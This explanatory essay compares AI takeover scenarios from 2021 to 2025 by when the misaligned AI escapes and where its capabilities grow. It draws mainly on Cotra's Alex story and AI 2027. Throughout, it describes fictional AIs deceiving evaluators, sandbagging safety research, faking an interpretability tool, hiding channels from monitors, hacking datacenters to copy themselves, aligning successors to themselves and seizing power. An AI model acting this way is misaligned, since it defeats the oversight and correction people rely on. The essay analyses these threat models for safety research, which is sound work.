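# Escape and capability growth in AI takeover scenarios written from 2021 to 2025

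## The scenarios and the events they put in order

An AI takeover scenario is a concrete account of how AI systems could gain control that humans cannot take back. Some are short stories, some are forecasts, and some are threat models, which describe one danger in enough detail that people can test for it. Most concern a misaligned AI, one with goals its developer did not intend. The scenarios differ on when, or whether, such an AI would copy itself out of its developer's computers. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a superhuman AI researcher that stays in its datacenter because it sees no reason to leave. In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a short story by the essayist Gwern Branwen, the AI escapes first and then becomes far more capable on machines it has hijacked.

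The order of escape and capability growth matters for preventing a takeover. If the AI does all its growing on the developer's computers and never leaves them, the developer can block every escape route and still fail to prevent a takeover. If it escapes early and grows elsewhere, the decisive period comes when the developer has little control, and a lot depends on the people who rent out computers or secure them.

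### Escaping, copying and growing

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large file of numbers. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. Despite its size, the file is practical to copy. In *AI 2027*, the weights of a model named Agent-2 take up about three terabytes, and Chinese operatives copy them in under two hours, in pieces of roughly 100 gigabytes from about 25 servers.

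Exfiltration, or escape, means copying a model's weights to computers the developer does not control. It is called theft when people do it and self-exfiltration when the model brings it about. The word "escape" can be slightly misleading, because the developer still has the original weights in both cases.

In practice, theft and self-exfiltration differ in who runs the other copy. A Chinese AI company runs the stolen Agent-2, training it further and using it to speed up research, so the model still has human owners. A model that has exfiltrated itself may have none, and an AI operating outside any human's effective control is a rogue AI. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) describes a case that is both theft and self-exfiltration, in which an AI called U3 hands itself to spies.

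After escaping, an AI might replicate autonomously, obtaining money and computers and running more copies of itself without human control. This ability is separate from the ability to escape, and developers can test for it in advance. In *AI 2027*, the fictional developer OpenBrain finds that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to hack into AI servers, install copies of itself there and evade detection, though it is unclear how well it would do over the following weeks. The test also does not establish whether Agent-2 would want to do any of this.

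Capability growth is an increase in what the AI can do. It comes from further training, better algorithms, or a successor model that the current one helps to design and train. Replication only adds copies of the same model, so it does not count as capability growth. When OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, it gets the labour of 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed, but each copy is no cleverer than it would be alone.

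Growth in the number of AI copies and growth in their capability can feed each other. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), imagines a model called Alex whose copies do research and development for the company that trained it. They design more efficient chips and earn money to buy more chips, both of which let the company run more copies. They also do machine learning research, which makes the copies themselves more capable. A large population of AIs can therefore become more capable, provided it has somewhere to run the experiments and the training. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3's enormous workforce speeds up algorithmic progress only fourfold, because coding labour is not the only constraint. An escaped AI with thousands of copies but nowhere to train a successor would have grown in number but not in capability.

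An AI can also evade its developer's control without leaving the developer's datacenter. Shlegeris (2024), in *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, uses "rogue deployment" for any instance of a model running without its developer's safety measures. The paper separates rogue deployments inside the developer's datacenter from those outside it, which require the model, an insider or an outside attacker to copy the weights out first. An AI that hacks its datacenter and runs itself there unmonitored has started a rogue deployment without escaping, a possibility Shlegeris thought people underrated.

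An internal takeover is a broader category in which the misaligned AI gains effective control of its developer's systems or decisions while still running on those systems. It need not begin with a rogue deployment. In *AI 2027*, the humans keep their monitoring in place for months while giving the AI more and more responsibilities. By the time the AI has completely subverted the monitoring, they are approving nearly everything it recommends.

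### A survey that left escape out

The disagreement about escape is fairly new as a subject in its own right. Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, compared seven of the scenarios then in circulation. They counted as a takeover any outcome in which AI systems with goals undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. Three variables were enough to tell the seven apart:

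- whether AI capabilities jump suddenly or rise gradually;
- whether one AI system takes over or many do;
- what misaligned goals the systems pursue, and whether the fault lies in the objective their developers trained them on or in what they learned from it.

Clarke and Martin listed six further variables: how far the AIs act as agents with large plans, how general their abilities are, how hard competition pushes companies to deploy them, what makes the takeover irreversible, how similar the AIs are, and how they interact with one another. The nine variables do not include escape or the place where the AI becomes more capable.

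The omission makes sense for these scenarios. In most of the seven, companies deploy AI widely and deliberately. These include Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) and Andrew Critch's "Production Web" (2021), in which automated companies end up running the economy for output that no longer serves people. AIs that already operate the factories have nothing to escape from. The AI starts out confined only in the older "brain in a box" story, where a single system rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. Even there, it must escape only if its developer neither chooses to release it nor is persuaded to.

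Researchers did not treat that story as the obvious default either. Clarke and Martin drew on a survey in which people working on AI safety and governance supposed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each route to it was. On average, respondents gave 16 percent to brain-in-a-box superintelligence and a combined 34 percent to two scenarios by Christiano in which society deploys AI widely and gradually loses control. They assigned the rest to war, misuse and other causes.

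Whether a model escapes matters more once a developer keeps its best model to itself. In "AI 2027", OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 from the public, and later uses Agent-4 for its own research while releasing a cheaper, weaker product. A scenario's writer then has to decide whether the model kept inside the company gets out.

### Four orders of events

In the first group of scenarios, the AI becomes more capable inside, without escaping. It runs with full permission on computers operated by its developer or the developer's customers, and it gains control from there. *AI 2027* belongs in this group, as does Cotra's story, in which the company itself connects its AI, Alex, to the internet. The 2021 scenarios by Christiano and Critch also fit if "inside" includes a whole economy of deployed systems.

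In Clymer's scenario, the AI, U3, becomes superintelligent before it escapes. It does so within the company that built it, and covertly takes control of the company's infrastructure. It then spreads to rival nations and to independent networks of its own.

In Branwen's story, by contrast, the AI escapes before most of its growth. The AI, which comes to be known as Clippy, takes over about a billion devices through a flaw in the Linux operating system and uses them to train itself to be much more powerful. The crisis in Gabriel Mukobi's *Scale Was All We Needed, At First* (2024) also begins with an escape. Google DeepMind's most advanced model gets out and then makes demands of the US president. One suggestion in the story is that it needs more computing power to improve itself.

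In other scenarios, an AI escapes but becomes little more capable afterwards. Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) includes several weak AIs that leak onto the internet and behave like clever malware. They are one of many disruptions in a world that is changing quickly for other reasons. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in 2024, about AIs that earn money, acquire computers and build up a large population.

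Alvin Ånestrand's *Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025) takes the world of *AI 2027* and adds escapes to it.

| Scenario | Date | Order of events | Where capability growth happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | 2021 | Growth inside, no escape | In systems that companies train and deploy across the economy |
| Critch, "Production Web" | 2021 | Growth inside, no escape | In automated companies |
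| Branwen, *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* | 2022 | Escape, then growth outside | On hijacked devices |
| Cotra | 2022 | Growth inside, no escape | In the developer's datacenter, before and after deployment |
| Hammond, *AI and Leviathan* | 2023 | Escape with little growth | Among human developers, over years |
| Mukobi, *Scale Was All We Needed, At First* | 2024 | Escape, then an attempt to grow outside | Before the escape, at the developer; the story does not cover growth afterwards |
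| METR, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* | 2024 | Escape with little growth | Mainly an increase in copies |
| Clymer | 2025 | Growth inside, then escape | Mostly at the developer, even after the escape |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | Growth inside, no escape | At the developer, through successors |
| Ånestrand, *Rogue Replication Timeline* | 2025 | Escape with little growth for weak AIs; growth inside, then escape for a strong one | At the developer until the strong AI leaves |

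Several of these placements are judgment calls. Ånestrand's timeline would take two rows to describe because two kinds of AI escape in it. Weak AIs begin replicating in mid-2026, with little effect. Agent-4, already better at AI research than any human, then breaks out in October 2027.

Mukobi's model could be classified under "growth inside, then escape", since it is its developer's most advanced system when it leaves. This report groups it with Branwen's Clippy because of its apparent goals after escaping, but the story does not follow it far enough to confirm that classification. Clymer's U3 is also hard to classify. It escapes, but the copy at the company continues to do most of the improving while the escaped copies work alongside it. In where growth happens, Clymer's scenario is therefore closer to *AI 2027* than to Branwen's.

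*AI 2027* includes an exfiltration, the theft of Agent-2, but "no escape" in the table means only that the misaligned AI at the centre of the story does not copy itself out.

The scheme is also imprecise because an AI must already be fairly capable to escape. Even Clippy must have acquired its hacking ability before it got out. Branwen's and Clymer's scenarios differ in how much of the growth is still to come when the AI escapes, which is a matter of degree.

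### What the authors were trying to do

The number of scenarios in the table that follow a given order doesn't measure support for that order, because the authors wrote them for different purposes.

Cotra assumed that a company races to train the most powerful model it can, that reinforcement learning on human feedback across many tasks keeps working as models get larger, and that the company takes only basic precautions against a takeover. She argued that if all three hold, a takeover is more likely than not. She thought the assumption about training was plausible, but adopted the other two as a starting point for discussion, without claiming they were true.

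She also called the story very unlikely in its exact form, and she simplified the order of events by giving Alex a distinct period in the lab before deployment. Cotra thought it more likely that companies would keep training models for years while people used them, with no real line between training and deployment. Her story is therefore poor evidence about the order in which events will happen, though it is better evidence that an argument for takeover doesn't need an escape, since hers doesn't include one.

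*AI 2027* is a forecast whose stated aim is "predictive accuracy". Its authors wrote it one period at a time, each following from the last, then discarded the result and repeated the process. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Of the documents covered here, it is the most likely to show the order of events its authors actually expected.

Even so, a forecast written as a single story hides much of its uncertainty. A story with ten uncertain events, each 80 percent likely given the ones before it, has about an 11 percent chance of happening exactly as written. Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, said in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working out a detailed hypothesis is valuable even when it is unlikely.

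A story has to take one branch at each turn, and the reader can't see how likely the author thought the other branches were. An author who thinks it 55 percent likely that the AI stays put would write the same scene as one who thinks it 95 percent likely. The plot of *AI 2027* is therefore a weaker guide to its writers' view than a footnote that calls escape possible but not the most likely course, and lists reasons this judgment might be wrong.

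Clymer and Branwen wrote cautionary stories. Cognitive Revolution's *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, a podcast episode that includes a reading of Clymer's story, presents it as fictional yet plausible, which seems the right standard for both. A story of this kind can show that a sequence of events is coherent, with no obviously impossible step, but not that it is more likely than another. Fiction may also favour escape because a breakout makes a better scene than a committee granting an AI slightly more autonomy, though *AI 2027* uses the committee version instead.

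METR's threat model had a more practical purpose, which was to help decide what to test AI models for. Replication suits testing because it breaks down into tasks that an evaluator can set, such as renting a server or installing a working copy of the model. Evaluators also want to know what a given model could do if it escaped now, so they treat its abilities as more or less fixed. This partly explains why such a document shows an AI multiplying without becoming more capable. Clymer co-wrote METR's threat model, and about three months later he published his story about U3, which is almost entirely about capability growth.

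## Cotra's 2022 story: deployment replaces escape

Cotra published her essay in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. It follows a fictional company, Magma, and its model, Alex, from the start of training to a takeover. Magma deliberately connects Alex to the outside world because the model is worth far more that way. After that, an escape would add little, and Alex never copies itself out of Magma's computers.

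### What Cotra assumes

Under one of Cotra's three assumptions, "racing forward", Magma doesn't pause even when its models are about to become capable of defeating all of humanity combined. Many safety researchers hoped that companies would push ahead until their models looked dangerous and then become more careful. Cotra was less hopeful because she expected somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, to keep going and everyone else to feel some pressure to keep up.

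Cotra also assumes that the training method, "human feedback on diverse tasks", will "scale far", meaning that a bigger model and harder tasks are enough to produce an AI that can do frontier science by itself. Alex first learns to predict text, video and other data, and then to imitate what people do at a computer. Magma then sets it a huge range of tasks, including maths problems, strategy games, programming and business advice. Alex gets more reward when human evaluators think it did well, with some automatic scores mixed in. Developers already used all of these techniques in 2022.

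Finally, Magma makes only a "naive safety effort". It doesn't want Alex to lie, steal or promote extremism, so it tests for such behaviour and trains out whatever it finds, but it takes only the most basic precautions against a takeover.

Her claim that a takeover is more likely than not depends on all three assumptions. In the comments under *Without specific countermeasures*, she put her own probability of doom from AI at about 25 percent, so she evidently saw a substantial chance that at least one of them would fail.

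### Alex in the lab

During training, Magma keeps Alex on its own servers. Alex works with downloaded copies of parts of the internet and has no live connection. Cotra also assumes that Magma's engineers can easily shut Alex down or go back to an older version.

Alex comes to understand its position very well. Its tasks include programming and machine learning research, and it has read a great deal about how people train models, so it very likely works out that it is one. It also learns what its evaluators like, and when they are mistaken about something, it scores higher by agreeing with them than by telling the truth. In Cotra's example, the Catholic Church trains a version of Alex in the 1400s, and that version would score higher by not saying that the Earth goes round the Sun. She calls this strategy "playing the training game", which means that Alex tries to look as good as possible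 to its evaluators, even when that conflicts with what they really want.

Magma's safety work changes how Alex plays the training game but doesn't stop it from playing. If the company hires more thoughtful evaluators, Alex learns their blind spots, and if it sets traps, Alex learns to judge when it might be in one. Being honest all the time would at best earn as much reward as playing the game, and only if training contained no case where Alex could see that deception would earn more.

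This is the most disputed step in the essay. In the comments, the alignment researcher Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout, asked why a model would come to value reward just because reward had shaped it. Cotra replied that she was agnostic about what the model Alex values. Her claim was about behaviour: a model that works out which actions score highest will tend to outscore one that doesn't, so training favours it whatever its goals are. That claim is weaker than "Alex wants reward", but it is enough for her story. Alex would behave well in the lab whether it wanted to help people or wanted something else entirely, and Magma couldn't tell which by watching.

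Alex's behavior does little damage at first. Like human employees, Alex flatters people, tells them what they want to hear and puts its effort where they will notice it.

### Deployment and the growth loop

Once Alex passes its tests, Magma puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to work on research. Magma can run so many because training a large model takes an enormous number of chips, which can then be used to run copies. The copies get internet access, and Magma may also let them make trades, hire people or operate machinery remotely if their work requires it. Alex therefore starts to affect the world when it is deployed, and its training continues, using the results of the copies' research as feedback.

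Magma directs the copies towards profitable work, such as developing better chips, robots and AI software. In Cotra's account, better chips and extra revenue let Magma run more copies of Alex, while machine learning research makes each copy more knowledgeable and cheaper to run. The larger, more capable population then does the next round of research faster. The machine learning research probably has the quickest effect, since a software improvement can reach every copy almost at once, while a new chip has to be manufactured. Cotra imagines this loop packing decades of innovation into months.

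People lose track of what is going on. Cotra compares Magma's researchers to someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. The researchers still send Alex rewards, but they can no longer judge individual decisions, such as how many widgets a factory in Tulsa should make this quarter. They rely instead on broad signs that Alex can influence or fake, like whether profits are rising and whether people seem better off.

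### Why escape has no work to do

A confined AI might want to escape to get internet access, more computers or freedom from its overseers. Magma gives Alex internet access on the first day of deployment and keeps buying it more computers. The overseers stay, but they understand less every week. If Alex tried to escape, it would risk alerting them to get things it is already getting.

Eventually Alex is strong enough that seizing control would serve its aims better than continuing to please people. How it does this depends on what it wants. If it wants a high number in Magma's records, its copies take the datacenter by force, edit the records and defend the building. If it wants particular people to enter high scores, it takes them hostage. If it wants people to believe that all is well, it shows them invented logs and reports. Cotra expects Alex to try to seize control even if its aim is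 unrelated to reward, because it would still do better without humans in charge.

Cotra doesn't describe Alex copying its weights to outside computers, or running on hardware that Magma doesn't own or rent, in any of these versions. Magma buys the extra hardware in the growth loop. The copies' work leaves the datacenter as software, chip designs, orders for synthesised DNA, payments and emails. Cotra mentions escape directly in a footnote, which sets aside cases where Alex "escapes from the box" during training. She thinks such cases are plausible, and counts them as one reason the real risk is greater than her story suggests.

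An appendix to *Without specific countermeasures* lists measures that might help more than Magma's do, including better computer security. Its stated purpose is to stop an AI from tampering with its rewards or its training updates. The appendix mentions AIs breaking out only in a parenthesis, as something to watch for when using them to look for security flaws. The list omits protecting the weights, which is striking four years later, though it wouldn't have helped in this story.

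Cotra never argues that Alex would stay in Magma's datacenters. An AI with internet access and a million copies could presumably install some of them elsewhere, and it would have a reason to. One commenter asked why Alex would need to overpower humanity when it could get all the reward it wanted by controlling Magma or its datacenters. Cotra effectively answered this in a reply to a different reader. She defined takeover as whatever an AI does to make sure that humans can't take back control, and noted that humans could physically destroy the datacenters. An internal takeover of Magma would therefore be unstable until Alex could also deal with the army. Backup copies elsewhere would be useful insurance in the meantime, but the story works without them.

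The more serious objection is that Magma might not deploy Alex at all. Another commenter tried to read the essay as an optimistic machine learning researcher would, and found deployment the least believable part. The commenter's reason was that large technology companies were already terrified of the liability and bad publicity that open-ended AI systems could bring. If so, Alex would stay in the lab with its connection cut, and escape would matter a great deal.

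### The simplifications that fix the order

Alex becomes more capable inside the lab without escaping partly because of how Cotra simplified the story. She has Magma train one general-purpose model, Alex, from scratch in a single enormous run, so all the abilities needed for a takeover are in the same system, and all the gains from the research loop go to copies of it. She also separates the lab from deployment, which rules out an escape while Alex is still weak. Finally, she has Alex arrive when research still moves at roughly its usual pace and then speed it up enormously, so people have little time to respond.

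Cotra says that this scenario is "not my mainline picture". She expected slower progress, models that keep training for years while people use them, and more specialised models that divide the labour between them. She kept the simple version because it was easier to explain and because she didn't rule it out. She thought that the sooner developers built AI able to transform the world, the more likely they were to build it in roughly this way, and she put the chance that they would do so within ten years at more than 5 percent. She also thought that her main arguments would still apply to the future she expected. The most important exception she saw was that, if progress were slower, there might be other models almost as intelligent as Alex, which people could use to help supervise it.

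Cotra's arguments about deception probably carry over to the world she actually expected, but it is less certain that the order of events does. In that world, models have internet access for years while they are still fairly weak, so one could escape early. They also have less reason to escape, since companies are already connecting them to everything. Which effect is larger depends on how soon a model can keep itself running outside its developer's control, and her essay doesn't address that.

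### Another Magma, another order

*AI Takeover Scenario with Scaled LLMs*, a 2023 story on the forum LessWrong, borrows the name Magma but reverses most of this. In it, Magma trains a language model that is superhuman at hacking and excellent at manipulation, then trains it further to maximise the profits of a small company, AI Test LLC. During this further training, the model has a terminal and live internet access, with very little monitoring.

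The model tries hacking a small Nigerian bank and makes far more money than it had by honest means, so training reinforces the habit. Doing the same on a much larger scale would take more web requests than a monitoring system allows, so the model looks for somewhere to run another copy of itself. It finds twelve suitable datacenters in the United States and breaks into one in Montana after an hour of looking for weaknesses. It deletes the jobs running there and starts the copy, then sends the next copy to China.

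Magma's staff start looking into the anomaly about twenty hours after the first hack. They switch off the original model within hours, but need another eight hours to persuade the US government to shut down the Montana copy. By then there are other copies in China, Iran and Europe. The copies offer the Chinese and Iranian governments help against the United States in exchange for computing power. A week after the start, the system is "substantially smarter" and has improved its own code so that each copy needs much less hardware. In another week it can design robots good enough to replace people, and then it kills everyone.

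The AI's capabilities therefore grow to roughly human level before it escapes, and continue to grow afterwards. The story's author concluded that copying the weights to other datacenters is a crucial step in almost any takeover while AIs are still at about human level. If so, protecting the weights from the model itself would be one of the best defences.

The two Magma stories treat escape in opposite ways, mainly because Alex is more patient than the hacking model. Cotra argues that if Magma catches and punishes a premature attempt, Alex will probably learn to wait until humans can't respond. An AI that acts while people can still switch it off has to escape to survive. The hacking model acts as soon as hacking benefits it, its developer notices within a day, and only the outside copies survive.

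The later story explains capability growth less well. The model goes from human-level to world-beating in two weeks, and almost the only explanation is that it improved its code and acquired more computers. The story never shows it training a successor. A commenter on *AI Takeover Scenario with Scaled LLMs* objected to an earlier step, saying that nobody would release a model from a simulation into the real world without watching it closely. The author replied that, according to some engineers, people do sometimes leave such a model unwatched for a day.

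### The lab line in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 almost no developer separated training from deployment as cleanly as Cotra had. Developers released new models every few months while they trained the next ones, and they trained them to browse the web and run code. In a 2026 technical report on a security incident, OpenAI describes a research environment where some training and test runs had browser or internet access, and says that the main model involved was an internal prototype not intended for release. A model can now reach the internet before anyone has deployed it, and a company can use it without ever selling it. The commenter who thought liability would keep models locked away was wrong at least about internet access, and Cotra's assumption that a model in training is safely cut off has also proved wrong.

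In that incident, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Cotra was one of the outside investigators. Her *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) sketches a route to takeover that still depends on the developer. Agents set up a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company and interfere with the monitoring that might find it. They recruit newer and more capable models, and the company hands over more and more of its work until they control the company. Unlike Magma's deployment, this one is covert, but the growth still happens on the company's computers and at its expense. She thought frontier agents would probably be able to establish such a deployment within six months.

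## AI 2027: the AI stays and builds its successor

The company in Cotra's scenario connects its AI, Alex, to the world as soon as it can, so Alex has little reason to break out. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself, yet its misaligned AI does not escape. The AI's job is to design the model that will replace it, and it uses that job to take power.

OpenBrain is trying to automate its own research. AI 2027 measures OpenBrain's progress with a multiplier. At a multiplier of 3, OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. The multiplier rises sharply during 2027, and all of this growth happens on OpenBrain's computers.

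| Date in 2027 | Best model | Multiplier | Events that bear on escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Agent-2 | 3 | Tests suggest that Agent-2 might survive and replicate outside |
| February | Agent-2 | 3 and rising | China steals Agent-2's weights |
| March and April | Agent-3 | 4 | Safety staff set traps that offer Agent-3 a way out |
| August | Agent-3 | 25 | The White House plans for a rogue AI |
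| September | Agent-4 | 50 | Agent-4 is misaligned but does not try to leave |

### From Agent-2 to Agent-4

The January tests don't show whether Agent-2 would want to escape, but AI 2027's notes describe it as mostly aligned, so it has no evident reason to. The result still affects where later growth happens, because OpenBrain cites the danger as a reason to keep Agent-2 private. The company also wants the model for its own research.

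Agent-3, which arrives in March, is mildly misaligned. It tells people what they want to hear and covers up its failures, but it doesn't plot against them. The safety team still watches for escape attempts. Weaker models scan its code for back doors it could leave through, and staff set traps. In one, an AI rights activist has supposedly got into the building and wants to move Agent-3 to an unmonitored computer. Agent-3 is clever enough to guess that such offers may be fake, so its good behaviour in these tests proves little.

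In August, a small group of US officials draws up a plan in case an AI goes rogue. They mainly fear that it would escape and ally itself with a foreign enemy. They and OpenBrain agree on an emergency system for shutting down any datacenter where something looks suspicious.

By September, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, so each copy does about a year's work every week. Each is better at AI research than any person. Training rewarded Agent-4 mostly for succeeding at hard tasks, and for honesty only where graders could check it. As a result, its goals are to keep doing research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down, and it gives almost no weight to what people want.

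A single copy of Agent-4 doesn't mind when OpenBrain switches it off, since this happens all the time. Only the population as a whole tries to preserve itself and its resources. A copy on a hijacked server would save the weights but lose nearly everything else the collective has. That may be one more reason for Agent-4 to stay, although "AI 2027" doesn't draw the connection.

Agent-4 stays at OpenBrain because staying suits it, not because security keeps it in. Its copies run the company's cybersecurity, and AI 2027 says it could probably break into some of the servers it runs on and control what the staff see.

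### The footnote on escape

AI 2027 addresses the possibility of an escape only briefly in its main text, asking "why would it?" As long as Agent-4 looks aligned, OpenBrain keeps giving it more responsibility, including the design of Agent-5. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors note in a footnote that earlier takeover scenarios often had AIs escaping from their datacenters. They think this is possible but not the most likely course, because the drawbacks for the AI would outweigh the benefits. The only drawback they name is that somebody would eventually notice.

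They then give three reasons why they could be wrong:

- Aligning a successor might be difficult. An AI that can't do it will lose its place to a model that doesn't share its goals.
- Getting caught might not be so bad. A company in a race might apply hasty, ineffective fixes to the copies still in the datacenter.
- Copies outside could act more aggressively and move faster, because they would no longer need human approval.

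Lifland explained the reasoning in a 2026 interview with Daniel Filan on AXRP. He credited the idea mainly to Kokotajlo, who had been arguing for it for some time. Lifland said an escaped AI would find few chips it could seize unnoticed, so the AIs inside the big companies would outgrow it. He put even more weight on influence, because an AI that stays can win over its company and then the government, and so direct the most powerful people in the world. He thought an AI would have the most reason to leave if it couldn't align its successor and expected to lose either way.

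The footnote's point about speed matters least in this story because its AIs are patient. Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than about acting early, since a delay of a few years would lose it only a tiny part of what it hopes to gain. The other two reasons depend on what happens after September.

### How Agent-4 makes Agent-5 loyal

OpenBrain soon becomes suspicious. Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety tasks, which suggests Agent-4 had been using part of its intelligence to do them badly. Probes of its internal activity show that it thinks about deception and AI takeover quite often. None of this is conclusive, and OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. In October a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The company adjusts its rules for the model and retrains it a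 little, and the warning signs go away.

This closely matches the footnote's point about hasty fixes. Being caught does Agent-4 little harm in this branch of the story, so the risk of being caught seems a weak reason for it to stay. However, this case isn't quite comparable to being caught escaping, because the committee had only odd test results to go on. An unauthorised copy on somebody else's servers would have been much harder to explain away, and two changed votes would have reversed the decision.

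Agent-4 has to solve its own alignment problem. At first it knows as little as people do about how training produces goals, but it has far more labour. Its 300,000 copies now run at 60 times human speed, while OpenBrain has about ten human alignment researchers with full access, helped by copies of Agent-3 whose judgment they can't trust.

OpenBrain has asked Agent-4 to align Agent-5 to the Spec, the company's written rules for its models. Agent-4 instead works on aligning Agent-5 to itself, and the two kinds of research look so similar that it can do most of this work in the open. It disguises the rest and gives needlessly confusing answers when people ask questions. It also holds back the small part of alignment research that might expose it, and slows any work that could lead to a replacement it doesn't control.

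Agent-4 also has to choose a goal for Agent-5. Its own drives are a complicated mix, and it can't tell which it would keep on reflection, so it postpones the question and builds Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

Filan objected that if alignment is so hard for people, it should be hard for AIs too. Lifland agreed that the two difficulties were probably related, but he guessed that Agent-4 would put at least a thousand times as much quality-adjusted effort into the problem as people had. He also thought it might be easier to pass on goals that already exist than to instil different ones.

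Lifland also suggested that any sufficiently advanced AI might end up wanting power, in which case Agent-4 wouldn't need to do anything. Filan pointed out that this wouldn't help Agent-4, because if Agent-5 wanted power for itself, it might want to take over from Agent-4. Lifland accepted this, and the story doesn't rely on his suggestion.

The extra labour helps, but Agent-4 also needs a way to tell whether Agent-5 shares its goals. If it had to judge by behaviour, Agent-5 could fool it as Agent-4 fooled OpenBrain. AI 2027 avoids this problem with a scientific breakthrough. In November 2027 Agent-4 comes to understand its own thinking in detail and rewrites much of its network as readable, though very long, code, creating Agent-5. Agent-4 can therefore inspect its successor and is building it from parts of itself, which should make the goals easier to preserve. Without that breakthrough,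 the first reason in the footnote would be strong, and Agent-4 might do better to leave.

### Taking power by permission

OpenBrain puts Agent-5 to work inside the company in November. Agent-5 could feed the staff faked code, but it considers the risk of detection too high. People can still read everything it writes, though they can no longer understand it. Agent-5 also builds a fake tool for reading AI thoughts, which gives correct answers in every test and then falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless.

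Agent-5 learns from the company's emails and Slack messages what evidence would alarm the committee, and makes sure that none appears. It offers better products, effective lobbying and help with military research, and the committee gives it more freedom in all these areas.

By December, cabinet officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress are consulting Agent-5 directly. OpenBrain sets up separate copies for classified work on specially secured computers, but Agent-5 has left itself hidden ways to pass secrets between them. It has spread well beyond the research datacenter, but people installed every copy. AI 2027 describes December as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control. Agent-5 still doesn't attempt a coup, because people could shut it down.

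In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public. The United States and China each set up special economic zones where AIs direct the building of robot factories, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. The Chinese AI, built by DeepCent, is also misaligned, and the two AIs secretly agree to support each other against the humans. Agent-5 forms this alliance without escaping, whereas officials had feared that a rogue AI would escape and join a foreign enemy.

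In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace deal in which both countries replace them with Consensus-1, a model the AIs design together. It serves the AIs, though its stated purpose is to serve both nations. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone.

Two and a half years pass between the loss of control and the attack. Lifland told Filan that the AI uses the time to make very sure it can survive on its own, though he admitted the team hadn't thought much about the exact timing. Some delay makes sense, because at the end of 2027 Agent-5 controls decisions but still needs people to make chips, generate power and repair machines. An escaped AI would also need people for this work, but would have far fewer working for it.

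The plan requires the committee, the armed forces and the public to keep trusting Agent-5 with more than they had before, and one firm refusal in 2027 might have been enough to stop it. An escape would require only one successful break-out. But the approvals aren't independent. People grant nearly all of them because Agent-5 is extremely useful and they are afraid of falling behind China, so somebody who agrees once will probably agree again.

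### Agent-4 in the slowdown ending

AI 2027 also has a second ending, in which the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that the half a million copies of Agent-4 have been using to communicate. The copies then have to write to one another in English on Slack, where weaker models can read every message.

OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers. They take frozen versions of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them and ask each one the same questions about its earlier research. The versions contradict one another. The researchers discover that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to read an AI's internal workings, and had hidden this so that it could use the knowledge on its successor. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to older models.

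Agent-4 never tries to escape in this ending either, which is harder to explain. It knows that people suspect it, and its chance of designing Agent-5 is disappearing. According to Lifland, this is when leaving makes most sense. Agent-4 is also a superhuman hacker and was running the company's security a few weeks earlier. AI 2027 says only that Agent-4 mostly keeps to its assigned tasks because people are watching more closely.

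AI 2027's notes on self-preservation may suggest a better explanation. If only the collective cares about survival, cutting the links between copies removes what would have wanted to escape. AI 2027 doesn't make this argument, and it would fail if even a few copies kept the collective's aims.

The rest of this ending goes better for people. OpenBrain builds a series of more transparent models, starting with one that reasons in plain English, and reaches an aligned superintelligence in April 2028. DeepCent's AI is still misaligned. It betrays its Chinese owners, also without escaping, by making a secret deal with the American AI in exchange for a share of the resources in space.

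### Whether the theft of Agent-2 counts as an escape

One set of weights does leave OpenBrain when Chinese spies and hackers steal Agent-2 in February 2027, before most of the capability growth in the story. China's leaders had expected to get only one chance and had considered whether to steal Agent-1 or wait for something better. DeepCent trains the stolen model further, so this is technically an escape followed by growth outside, the same order as in Branwen's story.

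But Agent-2 does nothing to cause the theft, and humans own it throughout. It also runs on chips China already had, which made up roughly a tenth of the world's computing power for AI. The theft is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI could find enough computers for itself.

The theft mainly affects the race. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026 but only two months behind by August 2027, even though it has much less computing power and is working at half the speed. Those two months are the main argument against pausing Agent-4. Lifland told Filan that China was still close at the time of the vote because of the theft. He also said the team had struggled to write a realistic good ending in which solving alignment took longer than a two- or three-month slowdown.

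The theft also contributes to the takeover, but less directly. The stolen model helps DeepCent develop the AI that later becomes Agent-5's partner and co-designs Consensus-1. But Agent-5 probably didn't need a partner. Lifland called the outcome overdetermined once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything. The theft's main effect is to leave OpenBrain less time to find out that Agent-4 is misaligned.

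### Sabotage by a less capable AI

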